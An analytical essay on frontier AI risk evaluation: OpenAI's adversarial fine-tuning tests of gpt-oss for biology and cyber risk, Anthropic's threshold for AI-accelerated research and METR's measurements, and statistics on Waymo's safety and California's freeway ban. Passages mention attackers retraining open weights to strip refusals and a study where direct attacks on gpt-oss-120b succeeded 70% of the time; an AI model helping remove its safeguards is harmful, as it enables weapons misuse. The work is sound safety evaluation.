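Before OpenAI ran the final experiments, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. Its recommendations had to be things OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights.

METR paid particular attention to the test of errors in published protocols, by its count the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten experts. OpenAI's conclusion that a model was below High therefore depended heavily on this one test, and an earlier version had overestimated the models' scores. OpenAI corrected the test, reran every model, trained gpt-oss further on similar problems and added the test with unpublished protocols. These changes made the negative result considerably more credible.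 One reviewer had wanted OpenAI to drop the published-protocol test from its criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because removing it would have left a major gap.

METR also asked for clear criteria for High, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them or explain how it had registered them. So OpenAI may well have had a decision rule, but outsiders can't check whether it followed one. OpenAI also approved METR's account under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to a confidential draft.

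### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI assessed the biological risk of gpt-oss in two ways. It compared the model with its High capability threshold to assess absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is in itself, and with other open models to assess marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to what people can already download. Both results were reassuring for gpt-oss, but the two can differ.

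Suppose a test measures dangerous skill from 0 to 100 and the absolute threshold is 60. If the best open model scores 35 and a new one scores 55, the new model is below the threshold but adds a lot of risk. If the best open model scores 63 and the new one scores 64, the new model is above the threshold but adds almost no risk. A developer that considers only absolute risk would release the first new model and withhold the second. A developer that considers only marginal risk would do the reverse.

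Judging a release by its marginal risk makes sense because the decision should weigh only the harm the release causes, and withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one. But small increases add up if every developer reasons this way. Suppose the best open model scores 40, and each developer will release a model that scores at most 3 points above the best open one. After seven releases, the best open model could score 61, which is above the threshold, without any developer breaking the rule.

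The original *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring what each model adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects any policy that makes an open release depend on comparison with the previous one. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and say that developers should consider both a model's total risk and the risk it adds.

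One remedy is to measure additions from a fixed date. If developers could add at most 10 points in total to what was public on that date, the fourth release in the example would break the limit. But a fixed limit applies only to developers who accept it. Once another developer has published a model that scores 61, withholding a similar one again does little good. A limit shared by all developers would work much better than one each company sets for itself.

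The open models available for comparison changed during OpenAI's study. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found to be generally weaker than the retrained gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out partway through, and OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art relies on them. If the study had ended a few weeks earlier, OpenAI might have reached a different conclusion. On the other hand, OpenAI did not give these three models the worst-case training it gave gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability. They did not compare gpt-oss with other open models on cybersecurity, where o3 was the only baseline.

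Gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for other developers. A year later, Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a successor to one of the models OpenAI had used as a baseline.

### What the negative result supports

As Grey and Segerie noted, tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *Declare and Justify*. Testers who fail to get dangerous behavior out of a model can infer that it is safe only if they have considered all the relevant threats, chosen tasks that any dangerous model could pass, and brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if they can't.

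OpenAI's tests are strongest on the third assumption. Its staff tried several ways to raise the scores, including letting the model answer many times and choose the most common answer, and none helped much. But they had fairly little training data and used simple tools. They also didn't restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

This assumption is harder to defend for open weights than for closed ones, because attackers will still have gpt-oss when better training methods and tools exist. OpenAI therefore needed to find everything the model could do with future methods as well as those of 2025, which no test can do directly. A developer could allow for future improvements by leaving a margin below the threshold, but o3 was already close to High in biology and the retrained gpt-oss was close to o3, so there was little margin left.

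The second assumption, about the tasks, is weaker. Wallace and colleagues mostly used harmless stand-ins for important steps in making a weapon. The result is reassuring only if a model that can't find errors in protocols also can't give a novice significant help. But a novice could get help with errors elsewhere. An attacker might ask an open model the questions that closed models refuse, and ask a closed model for innocent-looking laboratory advice. A reviewer suggested measuring this combination. OpenAI declined because closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That criticism is fair, but the combined threat remains untested.

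The tests deliberately covered a limited set of threats. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. Novices could download that version without the start-up's skill or money. Tse and colleagues think this interaction between capable teams and novices matters more than any single type of attacker, because one capable team can remove the safeguards for everyone else.

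Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, but they are much more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own. OpenAI was testing for misuse, so it had the easier problem. Its tests are good evidence that a skilled, well-funded team using only gpt-oss and mid-2025 methods could not get much more help with dangerous tasks from it than from o3. They are weaker evidence that the release was safe, because that conclusion also depends on OpenAI's unpublished reasons for placing o3 below High.

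### What happened after the release

Later testing has shown that gpt-oss-120b is easy to misuse even without retraining. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, direct attacks on the model succeeded 70% of the time, and it was substantially less safe than every proprietary model tested. This has little bearing on OpenAI's decision, which already assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals. It matters more to businesses that use the model as shipped and expect it to resist attacks.

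It is much harder to learn whether the worst-case estimate was right. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't monitor open models or trace misuse to its source. A lack of reported attacks using gpt-oss would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI judged correctly.

When OpenAI released its next open models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, it did not repeat the worst-case training. These models were versions of gpt-oss trained further to classify content, without new biological or cybersecurity data, and OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied. That seems reasonable for models with nearly the same abilities.

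Experts outside OpenAI have since endorsed testing an open model by retraining it as an attacker would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as necessary for assessing the worst case, and Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before an open release.

Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's own servers, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging keeps the decision reversible for longer, because the developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. It also gives testers time to find problems that a few weeks of testing before launch would miss. But staging can't replace worst-case training,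 because early users can't modify the weights as an attacker eventually could.

A developer also needs options besides keeping the weights private when a test result is alarming. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data and train again. OpenAI had already roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, with no clear effect on its biology scores. The Singapore Consensus cites more encouraging work in which filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning dangerous biology than safeguards added after training did. Tse and colleagues caution that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it.

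Open developers may soon need such methods. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Singapore Consensus puts advanced open models only several months behind the closed frontier. If that gap holds, an open developer could have a model with similar abilities in 2027, and an honest worst-case test would probably support withholding the weights.

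## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI left AI self-improvement out of its tests of gpt-oss. A year later, Anthropic had to judge whether its models had become good enough at AI research to speed up the company's progress. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI research because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner, perhaps before the safeguards against it are ready.

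### What counts as crossing the threshold

Anthropic's current policy gives two ways to cross. The first is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
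- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. Anthropic's example measures progress in effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as the extra computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

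Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally, so researchers must work 3² = 9 times as fast to triple the speed of algorithmic progress. She thinks the required speedup is likely 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

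Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical development work and have AI search them for threats, systematically assess its models' alignment, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It must also publish externally reviewed Risk Reports on all this. The policy's non-binding recommendations for the whole industry go much further. For example, they call for developers to show that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

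The threshold has changed several times since Anthropic introduced it in October 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the latest change, made on July 8, the threshold is not crossed if AI doubles the pace that Anthropic would otherwise manage but other sources of progress have slowed by half, leaving the overall pace the same. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might simply continue in that case. That is a reasonable reading of a threshold for runaway progress, and it lets Anthropic measure an actual trend instead of guessing how fast it would progress without AI. But Anthropic made the change one week before the assessment date of its August Risk Report, and the rule would be more convincing if the company had settled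 it well before applying it.

### Research tasks and time horizons

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied on suites of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Task suites are the easiest of these to repeat on a new model. One of them, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models went from about 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A model that failed was unlikely to be able to replace a researcher, so the test could once help rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Now that models pass, it is of little use for this, like the quick biology tests. Anthropic also accepts that public benchmarks can't measure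 how much AI speeds up AI development.

METR's time horizon is harder to saturate. It is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish such tasks in much less than 27 hours. By spring 2026, METR was running out of long enough tasks and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure.

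*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks and found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. It also found that horizons on METR's tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that continues for another six months, the longest horizon will be about 86 hours, or two working weeks.

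The 27-hour figure could mislead Anthropic's decision in either direction. It comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are the easiest tasks to train models on. Much of research is choosing what to work on and noticing that a result is wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. On the other hand, companies have stronger models than the public ones and can use far more computing power to run them.

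No time horizon (the length of the tasks a model can complete) corresponds to a doubling of the pace of progress, because a company whose models complete month-long coding tasks might still wait weeks for experiments to finish. The horizon can help show whether a large speed-up is possible, but it doesn't measure the speed-up.

### Asking the staff, and counting their code

Asking people directly about the speed-up is a poor way to measure it. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report and concluded that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because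 of evidence from outside the report.

Later surveys produced larger numbers without solving these problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish one survey's question and how long people spent answering it. It also suggests that the company leave such surveys out of system cards if it doesn't think they are informative. Cotra says that by November staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain from internal models, which she notes is close to her own estimate of 10. I give this agreement little weight because she calls her estimate very uncertain and the staff are guessing what they would have achieved without a tool they use all day.

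Output is easier to count than productivity, but no easier to interpret. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, and METR (2026) showed that very different speed-ups could explain this. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else that research requires, researchers would spend most of the time they save on other work. AI would then have to make coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If extra code is valuable in itself, they would move more of their time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would also need to know how researchers had changed the way they spend their time and how much the extra code was worth.

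### How the answer changed between July and November 2026

Anthropic found in its July 24 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold. The model was about as good at AI research as the earlier Claude Mythos 5, it was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and progress had not accelerated enough to meet the threshold.

The public version of the August Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

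METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 and thought the public version understated this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

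I think METR's criticism is fair. "Less than 2" and "about 2, and we can't tell which side" can describe the same data, but a reader who knows the threshold is 2 will draw different conclusions from them. Anthropic had handled the planning trial for Opus 4 better by saying that the result was too close to the limit.

METR published its review on November 5 together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. The table compares progress since October 2025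 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. It also includes the AI Futures Project forecasters' estimate of AI's share, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
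| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| The part due to AI, by Lifland and colleagues' estimate | 1.7 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace is 0.9 above its old level, and 80% of that is about 0.7, consistent with the last row. The policy doesn't require AI to account for all of the doubling, so this figure alone doesn't put Anthropic below the threshold.

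The interval is a bigger problem. Assuming it is roughly symmetric on a ratio scale, Anthropic could rule out a doubling with a 5% chance of error only if the estimate were below about 1.5, and could confirm a doubling with the same chance of error only if the estimate were above about 2.6. Any estimate in between, including 1.9, would be inconclusive.

The choice of comparison also matters, because the period from March 2024 to October 2025 includes the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as others, so a trend can steepen when developers adopt a new method, even if AI does no more of the research. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. It believes AI is now the main cause, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this.

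Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. Counting them makes sense because they are part of the company's progress, but a company can measure an internal model months before it would have released it. If the older data consist mostly of released models, the newer trend will look steeper than it is.

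METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores showed, which would make the recent change look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same answer by a different route. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces it through three versions of the company's filing for its stock market launch:

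- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

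One day before the last filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because the system card covers a single model, while the filing concerns where the company is heading.

### What Anthropic did about it

Anthropic committed to very little in its November 10 filing. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

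Some of the planned work was also well under way. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April, and in October it met its goal for finding ways around its filters. Starting early is good for safety, but it makes the threshold less relevant to these decisions because the company was already doing the work.

Outside review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The wording doesn't make clear whether review is also required when the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has. This hasn't mattered yet because METR was already reviewing Anthropic's work, but the rule should specify what happens in that case.

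The most costly step came on November 30, when Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in general releases so that safety and security can keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes new protections against unauthorized hacking. Faster progress is an obvious reason for such a delay, and the determination may well have influenced it. The policy did not require the delay, though, because its few remaining promises to delay depend on conditions such as a clear lead over competitors, so an executive decided what to do and for how long.

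### Can an experiment check a forecast?

An experiment in November 2026 could have tested the assumptions behind Anthropic's forecast, but not whether the forecast was right, because it was about models that didn't exist yet. Later results can show whether it came true. Both kinds of check require Anthropic to specify which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when, and it hasn't published any of these details. The policy also doesn't define how likely a doubling must be before the company "expects" it, so two honest people who both estimate a 40% chance could disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

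A checkable version might read, "We see a 70% chance that our AECI score will rise at least twice as fast from November 2026 to November 2027 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025." The company would also commit to a list of benchmarks and a method for dating internal models. It could give the forecast to an outside evaluator and publish it a year later, which would deal with Anthropic's concern that such details could help competitors. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment but couldn't publish them.

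One forecast of this kind proves little, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. A series is more informative. If Anthropic made ten forecasts at 70%, and those probabilities were accurate and the outcomes independent, there would be only about a 1% chance that three or fewer came true. Forecasts about next quarter's models would build a record much sooner than forecasts about next year's.

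A randomized trial of research work is the most promising design for testing the assumptions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

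With random assignment, nobody has to guess how they would have worked without the tool, as they do in surveys. Comparing a new model with an older one is also more practical than taking AI away from researchers. But this pilot used a single task, where success was easy to measure. Its 1.8 is the gain over another AI model, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's 4 to 9, which is the gain over having no AI, or with the policy's doubling of progress. A company would need trials on several kinds of research, including the choice of what to study, and a tested way to estimate how much a speedup in work speeds up progress.

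Even a good measurement can't support a threshold that is too precise. Suppose Anthropic wanted at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a doubling in pace, and at most a 20% chance of failing to rule one out when the true pace was 1.9 times the old one. With uncertainty like METR's, it would need about 60 times as much independent data, and no company releases that many models. If it only needed to rule out a doubling reliably when the true pace was 1.5 times the old one, about twice as much data would be enough.

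That is a good argument for adding an earlier threshold, an idea Anthropic raises in the policy. The company could begin its less demanding precautions at 1.5 times the old pace and wait for a doubling before starting the more demanding ones. The lower end of METR's interval is 1.5, so the October measurement would have triggered the first step without any forecast.

### Why waiting for the evidence may be too late

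Suppose a company tracks its pace with a 12-month average, and AI doubles the true pace overnight. After six months, the average has risen to only 1.5 times the old rate. It reaches double after a year, by which time the company has made two years of normal progress. If its safeguards then take another six months to build, they arrive after three years of normal progress. If the acceleration led to further acceleration, which is the situation the threshold is meant to detect, the pace would rise beyond double.

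A shorter average reacts sooner but is noisier, because it contains fewer models. Anthropic has admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterward, which suggests that this delay in detection is a real problem. A rule that relied only on observation would be easier to check, but could easily give the right answer too late to be useful.

Recent forecasts give mixed support to a rule that relies on forecasters. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' models gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times or more by November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, these forecasts were far too low, which is a reason not to base a major decision on one forecast. But they don't support the worry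 that forecasts will set off false alarms, because a company that relied on them would have acted too late.

A stronger objection is that Anthropic has a conflict of interest. It makes the forecast, keeps much of the evidence private and decides whether the threshold applies. It could forecast slower progress to put off an expensive obligation, or faster progress to impress investors. An outside evaluator with access to the evidence can reduce this problem, provided it is also allowed to publish its own probability of a doubling.

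How much evidence a company needs depends on the action it is considering. By the earlier arithmetic, a precaution whose downside is a tenth of the harm it would prevent is worth taking at any probability above 10%. A rough forecast is probably enough to justify logging and security work, especially since they take months to set up. A long halt has a much larger downside, so it needs a higher probability. A short delay falls between the two, and a company can use the time to collect the measurements it needs to decide whether to continue.

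## Driverless cars and the miles needed to show they are safe

Anthropic couldn't measure its pace precisely because no company releases enough models. Developers of driverless cars also lack data, because deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars are safer than human drivers, a company must either drive them an enormous distance or measure something more common than deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive.

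### The arithmetic of rare deaths

If a fleet causes F deaths per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would get through n miles without a death only 5% of the time. A fleet that does so has then shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than theirs. The distance is:

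n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For events this rare, the formula is almost the same as n = 3 / F.

A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, so failing to do so is weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

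To show that a fleet is safer by a given amount, Kalra and Paddock use a different formula:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring the fleet safer when it isn't, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of recognizing a fleet that is. A fleet with a death rate 20% lower than the human rate would have to drive about 11.3 billion miles to show it, which would take the 100 cars 518 years.

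Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. Chance alone typically moves the fleet's total by about 10, so a gap of 25 is just wide enough to detect reliably. Over 275 million miles, the expected totals are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. The formula for the required mileage divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so a smaller improvement takes far more miles to detect. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

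The number of miles needed also depends on what the regulator needs to know. Kalra and Paddock point out that a regulator might accept cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers, while expecting them to be better. If the limit were 20% worse and the cars were actually 20% better, the gap to detect would double, and the fleet would need only a quarter of the miles, about 2.8 billion.

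These figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, when it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The calculation also assumes that the cars and the way people use them don't change, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Developers update the software often, so few of a fleet's miles may come from the current version.

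### Counting injuries instead of deaths

More frequent events require much less driving. The table gives the miles needed for three outcomes, using Kalra and Paddock's human rates.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the event never happens | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
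| 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| 5% better | 215 billion | 3 billion | 1.2 billion |

Injury crashes are only a proxy for deaths. Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but each of those crashes is ten times as likely to kill someone. The car would cause twice as many deaths as human drivers, even though it would look five times as safe by its injury crashes. Nothing suggests that any real fleet is like this, but a count of injury crashes alone couldn't rule it out.

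Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the largest comparison of this kind. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from average human drivers.

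The company takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human figure comes from police records in the same counties. Waymo makes several adjustments to it:

- It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways.
- It gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes.
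- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.
- It adds an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters. Chance doesn't explain the result, since a 95% interval based on 183 crashes puts the reduction between about 79% and 85%. The remaining doubts are about whether the two groups are comparable. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, and the human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including those drivers is right for measuring the effect on today's roads, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver.

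Outside researchers have mostly commented on how far the results apply. According to Quartz (2026), analysts noted that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for publishing detailed data that supports independent research, but that is not an endorsement of the 82% figure. Waymo's methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. A study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, also found large reductions.

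Although Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, it doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. It groups them with serious-injury crashes and reports 95% fewer crashes in the combined category than expected, 3 instead of about 58. This category is a better proxy for deaths than all injuries, but it can't show how deaths alone compare.

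Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Waymo uses these crash statistics only after release, as a check.

### California's freeway ban

In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to decide whether Waymo's cars could keep driving on freeways without a person at the wheel. The problems began in the spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the events in the first two rows of this table. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes those in the other rows.

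| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
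| November 5 | Three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame | See next row |
| November 6 | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | The DMV barred driverless freeway operation from November 11 |

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The agency stressed that the November incidents came after restrictions and fixes meant to solve the problem. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

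Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and described the episodes as largely isolated. It also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, and said it was working with state officials to resume them. Its cars still drive on surface streets, but on freeways they have trained specialists at the wheel.

The crash statistics compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers are in injury crashes on surface streets. The DMV needed to know whether a particular failure on freeways, which Waymo thought it had fixed, was still happening and could kill a construction worker. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and even on surface streets it wouldn't count a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone, because that isn't an injury crash. The 82% reduction could therefore be accurate and still have almost no bearing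 on the DMV's decision.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the spring incidents caused no collisions either, so the table lists 16 times a car entered a construction zone without a collision. By the same arithmetic as before, this shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 17% per entry. Even that limit is too low, because several cars entered the same zone on the same day. If each of the four dates counts as one trial, the limit rises to 53%.

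Calling the incidents isolated understates the risk, because Waymo's cars share the same software and may well make the same mistake in the same scene. Seven entered lanes under construction on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. Waymo could fairly answer that human drivers enter construction zones too, and that the DMV published no comparison.

#### Whether a rule existed beforehand

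The DMV had the power to act, but its public statements don't include a decision rule for this kind of failure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published in April, announced that the department could limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions "when necessary for public safety". It gives no number or rate of incidents that would trigger these limits.

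The same regulations require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before it can offer rides in ordinary cars. Driving that distance without injuring anyone would show only that the injury rate is less than about 78 times the human rate. A new permit therefore depends much more on the safety case the company must also submit than on the mileage.

When Waymo returned to freeways in June, the DMV could have published a rule that any further entry into an active closure would suspend driverless freeway driving until a review. The incident on November 5 would have triggered it. The outcome would have been much the same, but Waymo would have known the consequence in advance and the public could have checked that the DMV followed through. However, a rule this strict would eventually lead to the suspension of any large fleet, even one that does far better than human drivers.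 A limit per mile would be fairer but slower to check. If the limit were one entry per 10 million freeway miles, Waymo would need to drive about 30 million miles without an entry to show that it met the limit.

The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban leave a similar gap. According to Potter, the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timeline. It would need to define "reliably" with a number. Testing the cars on staged closures would provide evidence much faster than waiting for real ones, because every run would include a closure. If the cars made about 300 runs without entering a closure, that would show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1% of such closures. The staged closures would have to vary, since the cars in Phoenix missed signs on a ramp while those in the Bay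 Area drove between cones, and a test built around one failure could easily miss the other.

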